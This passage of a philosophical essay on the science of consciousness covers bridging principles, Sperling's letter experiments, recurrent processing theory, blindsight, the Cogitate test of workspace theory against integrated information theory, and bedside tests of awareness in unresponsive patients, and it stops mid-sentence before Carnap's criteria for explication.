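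They could also say that the question makes sense only if the driver might have been in the same neural state, and behaved in the same way, without feeling anything. Hacker dismisses questions about zombies as misconceived. Since wincing and crying out are part of what gives "pain" its meaning, he might say that nobody can make sense of a creature that does all this for a lifetime and never feels pain. But Bennett and Hacker also insist that they are not behaviourists, and that someone can show every sign of pain without being in pain. If this can happen once, Bennett and Hacker need a further argument that it could not happen every time. Perhaps nobody would have had a use for the word "pain" if people had never shown their pains, but people who imagine zombies already have the word, and learned it from people who feel pain.

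Without such an argument, Bennett and Hacker are closer to Chalmers than they would like. They say neuroscientists can discover only that certain neural states are reliably correlated with an animal being conscious. Chalmers expects the same, and he can still ask, without attributing thoughts or feelings to brains, why the two are correlated.

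## Whether experience can be measured before we know what it is

Dualists, identity theorists and even Bennett and Hacker expect neuroscientists to find out which brain states go with which experiences. To do so, researchers have to be able to tell when someone is having an experience. Nobody has a "consciousness meter", as Chalmers (1998) called it in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, and he thought that nobody could, because consciousness isn't the sort of thing one can measure directly. With such a meter, the task would be easy. An experimenter would wave it at a volunteer while recording her brain activity, and note which activity went with which reading.

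### Bridging principles

Researchers rely instead on what Chalmers called bridging principles, assumptions they make before the experiment about which observable signs show that someone is conscious of something. The most common is that people are conscious of what they say they see. Since people experience many things without mentioning them, researchers usually extend this to whatever people could report. Monkeys can't speak, so experimenters train them to report by pressing a bar. But if a monkey could press a bar when a red light came on and do nothing else with the information, we would suspect an unconscious connection. Chalmers therefore suggested a broader principle, that information is conscious when it is directly available for controlling many kinds of behaviour. He called this global availability, which is close to what Block calls access consciousness.

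He then set out the search for neural correlates as an argument:

- Consciousness goes with global availability (a bridging principle).
- Global availability goes with neural process N (an experimental result).
- So consciousness goes with N.

N might be Crick and Koch's 40-hertz rhythm, for example. Only the second line comes from experiments. Experimenters can't test the first, because they would need another way of telling when the volunteer is conscious. Chalmers thought we accept the first line partly because of what we count as a conscious process, and partly because each of us finds that we can generally talk about and act on whatever we are conscious of.

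This limits what researchers can do with a correlate. If they look for whatever goes with global availability, they will find a mechanism of global availability, and Chalmers noted that this almost forces something like the workspace idea on them. They also can't use N to measure consciousness. A 40-hertz rhythm in a test tube almost certainly wouldn't be conscious. If N turned up in a patient who could not use the information at all, her doctors could not tell from the earlier experiments whether she was experiencing anything.

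A researcher who starts from a different first line may also reach a different conclusion from the same data.

### Sperling's twelve letters

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. When he asked people to name them all, they managed about four, though they said they had seen more. He then played a tone just after the letters had gone, high for the top row, medium for the middle and low for the bottom. People could now name about three of the four letters in whichever row the tone indicated. They couldn't know in advance which row that would be, so they must still have had information about roughly nine of the twelve letters when the tone came. According to Phillips (2015), Sperling thought the tone let people move letters from a rich but rapidly fading "iconic memory" into a smaller, more durable store that they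 could report from.

What follows about experience depends on the bridging principle:

| Bridging principle | What people experienced before the tone | Where to look for the correlate |
|---|---|---|
| People experience what they say they experienced | All or nearly all of the letters | The visual areas that briefly hold the letters |
| People experience only what has reached the systems for thought and report | About four letters, and the presence of others | The wider network that makes information available |

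Block accepts the first conclusion. He argues that experience "overflows" access, meaning that we are conscious of more in a complex scene than we can report or think about.

Cohen and Dennett (2011), in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, accept the second. In their view, people are conscious of the few letters they attend to and have an impression that there are others, which the brain stores unconsciously until the tone draws attention to them. They cite an experiment in which a computer replaced every word on a page with x's, except the word the reader was looking at. Readers did not notice, but they noticed at once if the rest of the page was blank, so they were aware that there was text around the word but not of which letters it contained. In a version of Sperling's experiment, some of the characters belonged to no alphabet, and people still said that they saw only letters.

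Block could reply that noticing a false letter requires comparing it with the alphabet, which people may not have had time to do for every shape they experienced. That is plausible, but the false letters still weaken his case because they show that people can be wrong when they say they saw a screen full of letters, and his argument relies heavily on these reports. It is also possible that the tone, which comes so soon after the letters, changes what people experience instead of revealing what they had already experienced.

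Later experiments have extended Sperling's result without settling how to interpret it. Lamme and his colleagues showed people a set of shapes, then a blank screen, then the set again with one shape possibly altered. People usually miss such changes, but they catch many more if a cue during the blank interval points to the relevant place, so they must have kept information they would otherwise have lost. *Symposium on Gross and Flombaum* lists this work among Block's evidence, together with a 2014 experiment by Bronfman and colleagues, in which people could judge how varied the colours were in rows of letters they were not attending to. They might have experienced the variety without experiencing the individual colours, if the visual system registered those unconsciously and made only the overall impression conscious. In all these experiments the brain retains more than people can report,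 and the dispute is over whether the extra information was conscious.

### Experience that nobody can report

Cohen and Dennett think that no experiment could favour Block. They describe a "perfect experiment" in which surgeons cut off the colour areas of a woman's brain from everything that deals with attention, memory, language and decisions. The colour areas go on working as before. When she is shown a red apple, she recognises it as an apple but says that she has no experience of colour. Even if red things used to make her tense, this one doesn't, because that reaction would also require a signal from the colour areas. A theory that puts the experience of colour in those areas implies that she is still experiencing red. Cohen and Dennett argue that if her denial doesn't count against the theory, nothing could, and they conclude that such theories are outside science.

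Something similar happens in real patients. *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (Block, 2007) describes a man known as G.K., whose brain injury makes him miss things on his left when there is also something on his right. When he says he sees no face on the left, a region that responds to faces is almost as active as when he reports seeing one. He may be experiencing a face without knowing it, or the activity may become an experience only when other parts of the brain can use it. Both possibilities predict that he will report no face.

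Block agrees that no direct test could decide between them, but he thinks the question is still a scientific one. Physicists draw conclusions about water too far away for any signal from it to reach us, because they understand the water they can examine. Similarly, he wants to choose the theory that best explains the psychology and neuroscience together, then apply it to G.K. He argues that if the machinery of access is not part of experience, researchers can explain both why people seem to see more than they can report and which brain activity is responsible.

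This is a good answer to the charge that such theories are unscientific, since scientists often apply a well-supported theory to a case they cannot check. But Block himself points out why this is harder to do with experience. We are certain that our ability to detect water is no part of what water is, but we don't have the same certainty about access and experience, because whether access is part of experience is what's in dispute. So Block's explanation has to be better than Cohen and Dennett's, and it isn't clearly better, at least for Sperling's results.

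### Recurrent processing and Lamme's proposal

Lamme (2006), in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, thinks the answer lies in the timing of signals in the visual system. When a picture reaches the eye, signals sweep forward through the visual areas, taking about 10 milliseconds at each level. Within 100 to 150 milliseconds they have spread through the brain, and cells that respond to faces have picked out any faces. Lamme holds that nothing in this forward sweep is conscious. According to his recurrent processing theory, people see a picture consciously when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones and the two exchange information, which helps the brain group the parts of the scene.

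Some of the evidence comes from magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt activity in the cortex. A pulse to the primary visual cortex about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears can stop people from seeing it. Pulses to higher areas have the same effect when they come earlier. This order fits the idea that the pulses block signals returning from higher areas to the primary visual cortex. If they blocked the forward sweep, we would expect the opposite order, because the sweep reaches the primary visual cortex first.

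It is harder to show that these exchanges are enough for experience when they stay within the visual areas. In one experiment that Lamme describes, volunteers watched for white vowels in a stream of black and white letters while squares sometimes appeared in the textured background. Half of the volunteers said afterwards that they had seen no squares, but their visual areas had still exchanged signals about the squares. In another experiment, monkeys had to report whether a figure was present. When the experimenters added trials with no figure, the monkeys became more cautious about reporting one, and the recurrent signals occurred even when the monkeys did not report a figure.

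Recurrent processing may still be enough for consciousness, despite these results. The volunteers may have seen the squares and forgotten them, and the monkeys may have seen figures that they weren't sure enough to report. Lamme therefore proposes to give neural evidence the same weight as reports, and to use it to settle cases like these. He would still accept the reports in clear cases, such as when people report a plainly visible picture. In those cases he finds recurrent processing when people are conscious of the picture but not when a mask has hidden it. Hidden pictures can still activate cells at the front of the brain, so activity there can't explain the difference. He concludes that recurrent processing is the key ingredient, and that the volunteers probably did experience the squares.

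Lamme defends letting neuroscientists overrule people about their own experience by comparing his proposal to classifying dolphins as mammals and sodium as a metal, which also went against appearances. He adds that recurrent processing, unlike the forward sweep, leaves a lasting trace in the brain, because it makes connected cells fire together and so strengthens the links between them. He infers that learning requires consciousness. His theory also predicts that when people learn something without being able to report it, they will learn about colours as they look rather than about wavelengths.

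These are good reasons for treating recurrent processing as an important category in brain science, but weaker reasons for thinking that it is always conscious, since a process could help people learn without feeling like anything. If the prediction about colours came true, workspace theorists could say that people had learned from unconscious processing of colour. Hidden pictures also activate the front of the brain, but this doesn't count against workspace theory, because the theory requires activity that sustains itself, and the mask cuts that activity short. When people clearly see and report a picture, both recurrent processing and the wider network are active, so these cases fit both theories. The unfolding argument against IIT is also a problem for Lamme, because a feedforward copy of a recurrent network could give all the same reports.

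According to Kozuch's *A new low*, the theory has recently lost popularity, partly because of evidence that seems to refute it, although its rivals now face awkward evidence too.

### What thermometers could take for granted

Optimists about measurement can point out that people built thermometers long before anyone understood heat. Liquid in a glass tube rose when things felt hotter, so its height seemed to indicate what people felt. They marked the tube at the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water and divided the space between into equal degrees. But this assumed that the liquid expands evenly, and to check that, they would apparently have needed to know the real temperature already.

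In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this circle by testing which kind of thermometer agreed best with others of its own kind. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. He didn't need a theory of heat to make this choice. By then people had long trusted thermometers over their own hands. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, although a thermometer shows that the water is at a single temperature.

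Perhaps neuroscientists can do the same. They could begin with people's reports of their experience, find a brain measure that agrees with those reports in clear cases, refine it, and eventually trust it when people are confused or can't answer. Lamme's proposal is much like this.

But Regnault could assume that heat was there whether or not anyone detected it. As with water in Block's example, nobody thought that being detected was part of what heat is. His test also would not decide between theories of consciousness. One laboratory might perfect a detector of recurrent processing and another a detector of ignition. Each detector might agree perfectly with others of its kind, and both might match people's reports whenever the reports are clear. But they would give different results for the squares in the background, and neither laboratory could show that its own device was the one that detected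 experience.

A thermometer can show that your hands misjudged the water's temperature, but not that the water failed to feel cool to one hand and warm to the other. A consciousness meter would have to measure how things feel. Still, researchers sometimes have good reason to correct people's reports of what they experience. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* cites a finding that people report the word "shot" more readily than a similar-looking obscene word. Probably both words looked equally clear and people were reluctant to say the obscene one. This correction is convincing because we already know that embarrassment affects what people say. To correct the volunteers who said they saw no squares, Lamme needs comparably good evidence that they saw the squares and forgot them.

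### Blindsight and caution

Lamme counted blindsight as a clear case where experience is absent. Patients with blindsight guess correctly about things they say they can't see, but the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that they may have very poor conscious vision that they are reluctant to call seeing.

His argument relies on signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such tasks. Suppose that an experimenter sometimes shows a woman a faint light and sometimes nothing, and each time asks whether there was a light. Her answers depend on how well her visual system separates lights from background noise, and also on how strong a signal she requires before she says yes. Researchers measure the first of these, her sensitivity, as

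d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of lights that she reports, F is the share of blank trials on which she wrongly reports one, and z turns each share into a position on a bell curve. If her sensitivity is 1 and she is extremely cautious, she might report only about 2 lights in every 100. Now the experimenter shows one light and one blank in random order, and makes her say which was the light. Her caution no longer matters, because she just has to pick the stronger signal, and according to the theory she will be right 76 per cent of the time. These results look like blindsight, but a faint experience and a cautious way of answering would be enough to produce them.

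However, a merely cautious person would presumably act on her faint impressions when she had something to gain. Lamme notes that patients with blindsight never spontaneously respond to the things they deny seeing, even after extensive training, although monkeys with similar damage do. *The hatching of consciousness* describes Phillips's view as a minority one with strong arguments against it.

Here too the verdict depends partly on the bridging principle. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* describes two approaches. Some researchers count a person as conscious of a stimulus if she can tell it apart from others at better than chance. On that principle, blindsight of the usual kind is impossible by definition. Others go by what she says about her awareness, so they accept a patient's sincere denial unless they have some reason to doubt it.

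The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and his colleagues want to make more use of such patients. Their May 2026 paper in *Neuron*, which Neuroscience News covered in *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*, criticizes most current experiments. When a mask stops a volunteer from seeing a digit, it also makes her worse at using information about the digit, so the brain activity that distinguishes seen from unseen digits may only reflect how well her brain processed them. Lau's team thinks binocular rivalry and very faint stimuli raise the same problem, and that many of the "markers" people use to argue that animals, fetuses or AI systems are conscious may track information processing rather than experience.

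Blindsight could help because the patient can do a task without reporting any experience. Ideally, researchers would compare two conditions in which people perform equally well but report seeing the stimulus in only one. The remaining difference between the conditions would then be hard to explain by how well the brain processed the stimulus. This would be a real improvement on masking, but it would still rely on the patient's report to show that experience was absent. If Phillips is right, researchers would be comparing clear experience with faint experience. Such comparisons are also hard to arrange in people without brain damage. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* describes an unsuccessful attempt to produce blindsight for emotional expressions in healthy volunteers.

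### What experiments without report still assume

Hesse and Tsao avoided reports by inferring what monkeys saw from their eye movements. Such experiments help researchers separate seeing from reporting what one sees. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) find in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that when volunteers don't have to report, activity in the prefrontal cortex usually shrinks considerably, while activity in the sensory areas stays much the same. But most of these studies still link some parts of the prefrontal cortex with conscious seeing. The results count against the idea that consciousness requires very widespread activity, but they don't show that the visual areas are enough on their own.

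These experiments still require a bridging principle. Hesse and Tsao could trust the eye movements because such movements had matched button presses in human volunteers. The method therefore still depends on reports, although they came earlier and from other subjects.

Removing the report doesn't remove access either. In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis. Her brain responded as a healthy person's would, and the activity lasted 30 seconds, until Owen asked her to stop. Block takes this as evidence that she was conscious, although she could not speak or move to show it. But she had to understand the instruction and carry it out, so she had access to information. Similarly, a volunteer who watches pictures without pressing any buttons can still think about them. To test whether experience overflows access, researchers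 would have to remove access as well, and then they would face the same problem as with the woman who denies seeing the colour of the apple.

### Mudrik and colleagues' two conditions

Mudrik and colleagues propose to end the dispute by changing how researchers use Block's distinction. Block treated phenomenal and access consciousness as two kinds of consciousness, but Mudrik and colleagues think each is only a necessary condition for consciousness. To be conscious, information must have the right form to feel like something, and other systems in the brain must have access to it, so that it can make at least some difference to thought or behaviour. On this view, G.K. does not experience a face unless some further system has access to the activity in his face area.

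They hope this will make rival theories complementary. IIT and recurrent processing theory would help explain what gives information the right form, while workspace theory and attention schema theory would help explain access. They compare this to the old dispute about colour vision, in which one theory held that the eye has three kinds of receptor and another that the visual system contrasts red with green and blue with yellow. Both theories were right about different stages of the process.

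Mudrik and colleagues also take a moderate position on Sperling's letters. They say that experience can overflow report, because memory and language limit what people can put into words, but it cannot overflow access. If someone can name only four letters but insists that she richly experienced the whole display, both reports are data, and researchers shouldn't use the first to dismiss the second. This is sensible advice, though she may report a rich experience because she mistakenly thinks she saw every letter.

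Mudrik and colleagues insist that the change is more than wording. Their new definition gives researchers a clearer programme, since they can compare theories of access without expecting them to explain why red looks the way it does. But it can't settle the disagreement with Block, who had already argued that no definition of "conscious" could solve his puzzle, because one could always restate the puzzle in other words. The claim that information without access feels like nothing is a claim about the brain, so Mudrik and colleagues need evidence for it. Their best evidence is the prefrontal activity that remains when volunteers don't have to report, but some of that activity may come from volunteers thinking about what they have just seen.

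## What experiments comparing the theories have settled

In 1998 Christof Koch bet David Chalmers a crate of fine wine that scientists would locate the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) describes how Koch conceded on a New York stage in 2023 by handing Chalmers a bottle of Madeira. Chalmers expects neuroscientists to find out which brain processes go with experience. He bet only that this would take longer than Koch thought, so the hard problem was not at stake.

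In Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, the philosopher Tim Bayne says that in 2022 he and Anil Seth listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and that in 2024 Robert Kuhn, using broader criteria, counted more than 200. Also in 2022, Itay Yaron and his colleagues surveyed experiments on the leading theories. Only 15 per cent of the experiments challenged a theory. Researchers had designed 35 per cent in advance to test theoretical predictions, and only 7 per cent tested more than one theory. Yaron's team could also predict from an experiment's methods alone which theory it would support. One likely reason is that volunteers who have to report what they see show more prefrontal activity, which favours workspace theory.

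### The Cogitate experiment

Three of Yaron's co-authors, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, led an attempt to do better through an adversarial collaboration called Cogitate. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree before an experiment on what each theory predicts and which results would count against it. Planning began in Seattle in March 2018, according to ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Stanislas Dehaene represented workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Koch represented IIT. Chalmers also helped devise the predictions. The team registered a first version of its plans before collecting data, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues later published both sides' predictions in a journal article, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting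 predictions* (2023).

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the full results in *Nature*. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed data from 256 people. They scanned 120 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and is good at showing where activity occurs but poor at showing when. For another 102 they used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and has the opposite strength and weakness. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Electrodes show both the location and the timing of activity precisely, but only where surgeons have put them.

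The volunteers watched faces, objects, letters and "false fonts", which are shapes that look like letters but belong to no alphabet. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks the volunteers had to spot a particular face and a particular object, and in others a particular letter and a particular false font. In each block, the other two categories didn't matter to the task. The pictures faced left, right or forward, but their direction never mattered.

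Unlike in a masking experiment, everyone could see every picture clearly. Neither side could therefore blame a failed prediction on a faint stimulus. And because many of the pictures were irrelevant, the researchers could study what happens when people see something they have no reason to report. The two sides disagreed on three points:

| | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction |
|---|---|---|
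| Where the brain holds information about what the person sees | Mostly at the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the person sees the picture | A short burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appears and another when it goes |
| Which areas synchronise | Early visual areas with areas that respond to faces or objects, as long as the picture is there | The prefrontal cortex with areas that respond to faces or objects, briefly |

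### Where, when and in step with what

To test the first prediction, the researchers trained programs to tell from the recordings whether someone was looking at a face or an object. The programs were right more than 95 per cent of the time with electrodes at the back of the cortex and about 70 per cent of the time with prefrontal electrodes, where guessing would be right half the time. The training data came from trials in which faces and objects were irrelevant to the task, and the test data came from trials in which they were relevant, so the prefrontal signal didn't depend on the task.

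Both theories passed this part of the test, but workspace theory did badly on finer details. Programs could use activity at the back of the cortex to tell which way a face was pointing, but they could not do this with prefrontal activity recorded by electrodes or fMRI. With prefrontal activity recorded by MEG, they were right 35 per cent of the time when guessing would give 33, and even this small signal may have leaked from areas further back. The prefrontal electrode recordings also contained no detectable information about which face or object the person saw. The volunteers did see these details, so the prefrontal cortex should carry them if it helps to broadcast everything people are conscious of.

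IIT correctly predicted that adding prefrontal recordings to those from the back of the cortex would not make the programs more accurate. This is weak evidence for IIT, because the result also fits workspace theorists' view that the prefrontal cortex passes information on without adding to it.

On the second prediction, IIT met the agreed criteria, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex showed activity that lasted as long as the picture did. Most face-selective electrodes responded only when the face first appeared. Information about which way a face pointed also faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds.

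Workspace theory failed this test. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. The same analysis found such pairs at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect them. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode with both responses, but they came after 0.15 seconds, earlier than the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds the theory had predicted. This is probably the most damaging result for workspace theory. When a blank screen replaces a face, the person's experience clearly changes, so the workspace should have registered the change.

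Neither theory's third prediction came true on the measure of synchrony that both sides had agreed to. Early visual areas synchronised with areas that respond to faces or objects, but only briefly and at lower frequencies than IIT had predicted. Most of this synchrony was probably just both areas responding to the same picture. An exploratory analysis using another measure found brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the face and object areas at about the time workspace theory predicted. It found no lasting links of the kind IIT requires. Their absence matters because, according to IIT, an experience depends on how units affect one another, so lasting activity is not enough. But only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so IIT's failure is less certain than workspace theory's.

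### How the two sides took it

IIT's proponents concluded that the results supported their overall claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They blamed the missing synchrony mainly on the shortage of electrodes, and suggested that it might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The shortage of electrodes is a fair excuse, but the suggestion about lower frequencies changes the prediction after the result, so it needs a new experiment. The claim about sufficiency also goes beyond the data, because every volunteer had a working prefrontal cortex that responded to the pictures.

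Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, observes that each side read the data as partly vindicating its own theory. Workspace theorists can point out that activity in the prefrontal cortex distinguished faces from objects even when the task didn't require it. They could also say that volunteers paid little attention to the moment a picture vanished, since the task didn't depend on it. But the prefrontal cortex responded when an irrelevant picture appeared, and the task didn't depend on that moment either.

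Other researchers doubted that the experiment had tested the theories. Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, thought the team had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction, The New York Times reported. The psychologist Joel Snyder complained that other theories could have led to the same predictions. Ferrante and colleagues partly agree. Some higher-order theories also imply that the prefrontal cortex holds what people see, so the details missing from it count against those theories too. Recurrent processing theorists also expect to find this information at the back of the cortex, so finding it there does not support IIT alone.

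Seth was delighted with the study. He didn't expect the theorists to give up their own ideas, but he hoped other people would change their minds. That seems the right way to judge the study. Someone with no stake in either theory now has better reason to doubt that the prefrontal cortex represents everything a person sees, and some reason to doubt that lasting synchrony in the visual areas is necessary for seeing.

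### What the experiment could not test

Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where and when the brain might do what each theory requires, because it is hard to test the mathematical or computational core of either theory directly. For example, they did not measure Φ. IIT's proponents expect Φ to be highest at the back of the cortex because of how that region seems to be wired. If they were wrong, they could keep their equation and look for a high Φ elsewhere. Dehaene could likewise keep the idea of a workspace and place part of the workspace outside the prefrontal cortex.

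The researchers also had no unseen pictures to compare with the seen ones. Activity that lasts as long as a picture is shown may therefore reflect the visual system's processing of the picture rather than the person's experience of it. The researchers reply that they were trying to find fault with the theories, and that a mechanism necessary for consciousness should be active whenever someone clearly sees something. This is a good reason to count failed predictions against the theories, but it also means that successful predictions give them little support.

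Even a complete success for either theory would not have helped solve the hard problem, since Chalmers could have accepted the result and still asked why the predicted brain activity comes with experience. Lasting synchrony would not have shown that an experience is identical with a cause-effect structure, because a law might connect the two instead. Chalmers, Dehaene and Tononi, who all co-authored the *Nature* paper, could agree on the experiment because its outcome did not depend on which of them was right about the hard problem.

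More tests are under way. The Cogitate team designed a second experiment and registered its plans for the fMRI and MEG parts. It has also made the data from the first one public, and *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026) describes the MEG recordings. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded Cogitate, is paying for a series of such collaborations. In one of them, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, as described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026). Their co-authors include Tononi and Koch, as well as Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop workspace theory. Researchers can record from many more places in an animal's visual areas, which may show whether the missing synchrony was due only to too few electrodes.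 But monkeys and mice can't say what they see, so the researchers will have to rely more on a bridging principle.

### Four responses in 2026

In "Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?", published in *Neuron* in October 2026, the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argue that the theories have not. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that their working title was "All Theories of Consciousness Are Bullshit". They point out that both theories came through Cogitate largely intact, although the data had challenged predictions of each. They think the theories are so abstract that their supporters can accommodate almost any result, so that "negative findings become 'implementation problems'". They want researchers to collect solid data first and build new theories from it. Both men had also signed the comment by Klincewicz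 and colleagues that defended calling IIT pseudoscience.

Their complaint fits some of what happened after Cogitate, such as the suggestion that synchrony might turn up at another frequency. But Yaron's survey makes their remedy less convincing. Most of the hundreds of experiments researchers had already done were not designed to test a theory's predictions, which is one reason so many theories survived. Cogitate found problems with both theories because each theory's supporters had to say in advance what they expected.

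Yang instead argues that experiments rarely settle anything when theorists disagree about what consciousness is and not about what it does. He proposes to leave the hard problem aside and ask what conscious access does. When a driver looks at a traffic light, the light reaching her eyes can vary continuously in wavelength and brightness, but she needs a category to reason that red means stop. Yang suggests that conscious access is the translation of continuous signals into discrete symbols, along with a way to translate back. If he is right, brain areas that process continuous signals should respond similarly to similar shades. After the translation, the brain's responses to different reds should be nearly the same, and sharply different from its responses to amber.

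This is a testable idea, and the Cogitate results fit it fairly well, since the prefrontal cortex distinguished faces from objects but not one face from another. However, Ferrante and colleagues could not rule out that the volunteers still paid some attention to the categories when they were irrelevant, which might also explain the result. Yang is only partly right about why the contest had no winner, because some of the predictions about where and when activity occurs were wrong.

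The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), by the philosopher Francis Fallon and Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, blames the common assumption that waking consciousness is a continuous stream. Fallon and Pitts suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, "full of offbeat notes and uneven rhythms". This would affect how to interpret Cogitate's second test, in which both sides assumed that a volunteer went on experiencing a face for as long as she looked at it. If she experienced it only now and then, activity that lasted the full 1.5 seconds would be a poor match for her experience. But it is hard to see how she could tell, because checking whether she is still experiencing the face may bring the experience back.

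Dolan (2026) reported in November, in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, that the neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron place "raw sentience" in the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. They think researchers have been looking in the wrong part of the brain. Much of their evidence concerns pain. Surgeons who stimulate the cortex electrically can make people see flashes or hear sounds, but they almost never cause pain, even when they stimulate areas that normally respond to it. A patient with extensive damage to those areas could still feel pain. In 2001, Devor's team made rats profoundly unresponsive by injecting a tiny dose of anaesthetic into one part of the brainstem.

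Most neuroscientists would say the rats became unresponsive because the brainstem keeps the cortex running. Crick and Koch compared the brainstem to a television's electrical supply. Both accounts predict that the rats would become unresponsive, so this result doesn't help decide between them. The evidence from stimulation can also be read another way. Starr (2026), in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*, notes that pain has no single dedicated area in the cortex. If pain depends on several areas at once, stimulating one of them might not be enough to cause it.

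Better evidence comes from children born without most of the cortex. Some of them recognise familiar people and seem to show joy or pain. If they have experiences, the cortex can't be necessary for all experience. But as Starr says, behaviour alone cannot establish that they have experiences, and workspace theorists could reply that the behaviour is unconscious.

Devor and Baron also use Block's terms in an unusual way. By phenomenal consciousness they mean the bare sense of being present, which remains when someone closes her eyes and covers her ears, and they count particular sights and sounds as access consciousness. For Block, the look of a red light is a standard example of phenomenal consciousness. So even if Devor and Baron are right about the brainstem, the driver's experience of red may still occur in the cortex. Cogitate could not have shown whether the brainstem gives rise to a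 constant background of experience, because the volunteers were awake throughout and the predictions were about how the cortex responds to different pictures.

### Awareness in unresponsive patients

Goodale and Owen's best example of progress without a grand theory is Owen's own work. After the woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state imagined playing tennis in 2006, researchers found other patients who could do the same, and some who could answer questions by imagining one thing for yes and another for no. In a much larger study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Yelena Bodien and her colleagues used fMRI, scalp electrodes or both to test 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside. Sixty of them, or 25 per cent, followed instructions to perform a mental task.

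The true share may be higher, because the test is hard and conscious patients can fail it. Bodien's team also tried it on 112 patients who could respond to commands at the bedside, and only 43 passed.

Doctors therefore also want a test that doesn't require the patient to do anything. One is the perturbational complexity index. A doctor sends a magnetic pulse into the patient's cortex and records the response with electrodes on the scalp. In someone who is awake, the response spreads to many areas, which respond in different ways. In dreamless sleep, it tends to stay near the pulse or spread as a simple wave. A computer compresses the recording, much as it would compress a photograph, and a more complicated response gets a higher score because it is harder to compress.

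Silvia Casarotto and her colleagues tested the index in 2016 on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, including some who had been asleep or under anaesthesia. A single cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. They then tested 38 patients who showed small but definite signs of awareness, and 36 of them scored above the cut-off. Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, calls the index the most notable of the new diagnostic tools moving toward clinical use. Its history does not quite fit Goodale and Owen's account, because its developers took the idea from IIT. A theory can evidently lead to a useful measurement even if its central claim is false.

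Neither test required anyone to solve the hard problem, because the doctors were asking whether a patient was conscious, not why brain activity comes with experience. For that, they needed a sign of consciousness that they could check on people who can speak. Ketamine provided a particularly good check in 2015, when Simone Sarasso and his colleagues gave volunteers different anaesthetics and measured the index while they were unresponsive. The index was low under propofol and xenon, and those volunteers remembered nothing when they woke. It stayed high under ketamine, and those volunteers reported vivid dreams afterwards. A dualist and an identity theorist could both accept this as evidence that the index tracks consciousness without changing their minds about what consciousness is.

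The theories matter again when the two kinds of evidence conflict. Casarotto's team also tested 43 patients in a vegetative state and found that nine scored above the cut-off, although none showed any sign of awareness at the bedside. This suggests that the nine were conscious but could not show it, like the volunteers on ketamine. But the volunteers could use what they had experienced once they woke up. If an injury has left the activity in a patient's cortex complex but cut it off from the systems for thought and memory, Block would say that she may still be having experiences, while Cohen and Dennett would say that she is not.

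## When a scientific answer changes the subject

Theorists of consciousness are often less clear about which question they are asking than the doctors who tested unresponsive patients were. In 1995 Chalmers complained that papers on consciousness tend to follow a pattern. The author opens with the mystery of experience and regrets that nobody has a theory of it. Halfway through, the author becomes more hopeful and presents a theory of something more straightforward, such as how people report their mental states. The author ends by declaring that consciousness is tractable after all, and the reader feels like the victim of a "bait-and-switch".

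However, scientists often make progress by replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and few people accused them of changing the subject. So Chalmers has to show both that a scientist's concept of consciousness differs from the everyday one and that the difference matters to the question people were asking.

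### Carnap's method

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication, and described it most fully in a 1950 book on probability. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) divides the method into two steps. The first is to identify which use of the old word needs replacing, with the help of examples and informal remarks. For instance, the logician Alfred Tarski wanted an exact concept for "true" as in "true sentence", but not as in "true friend". The second step is to give explicit rules for using the new concept.

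Because the old concept is vague, Carnap did not think that a replacement could be correct or incorrect, only more or less satisfactory. He proposed four criteria for judging one. They are easiest to see in one of his own examples, in which physicists replaced "warm" and "warmer", as people judge them by touch, with temperature:

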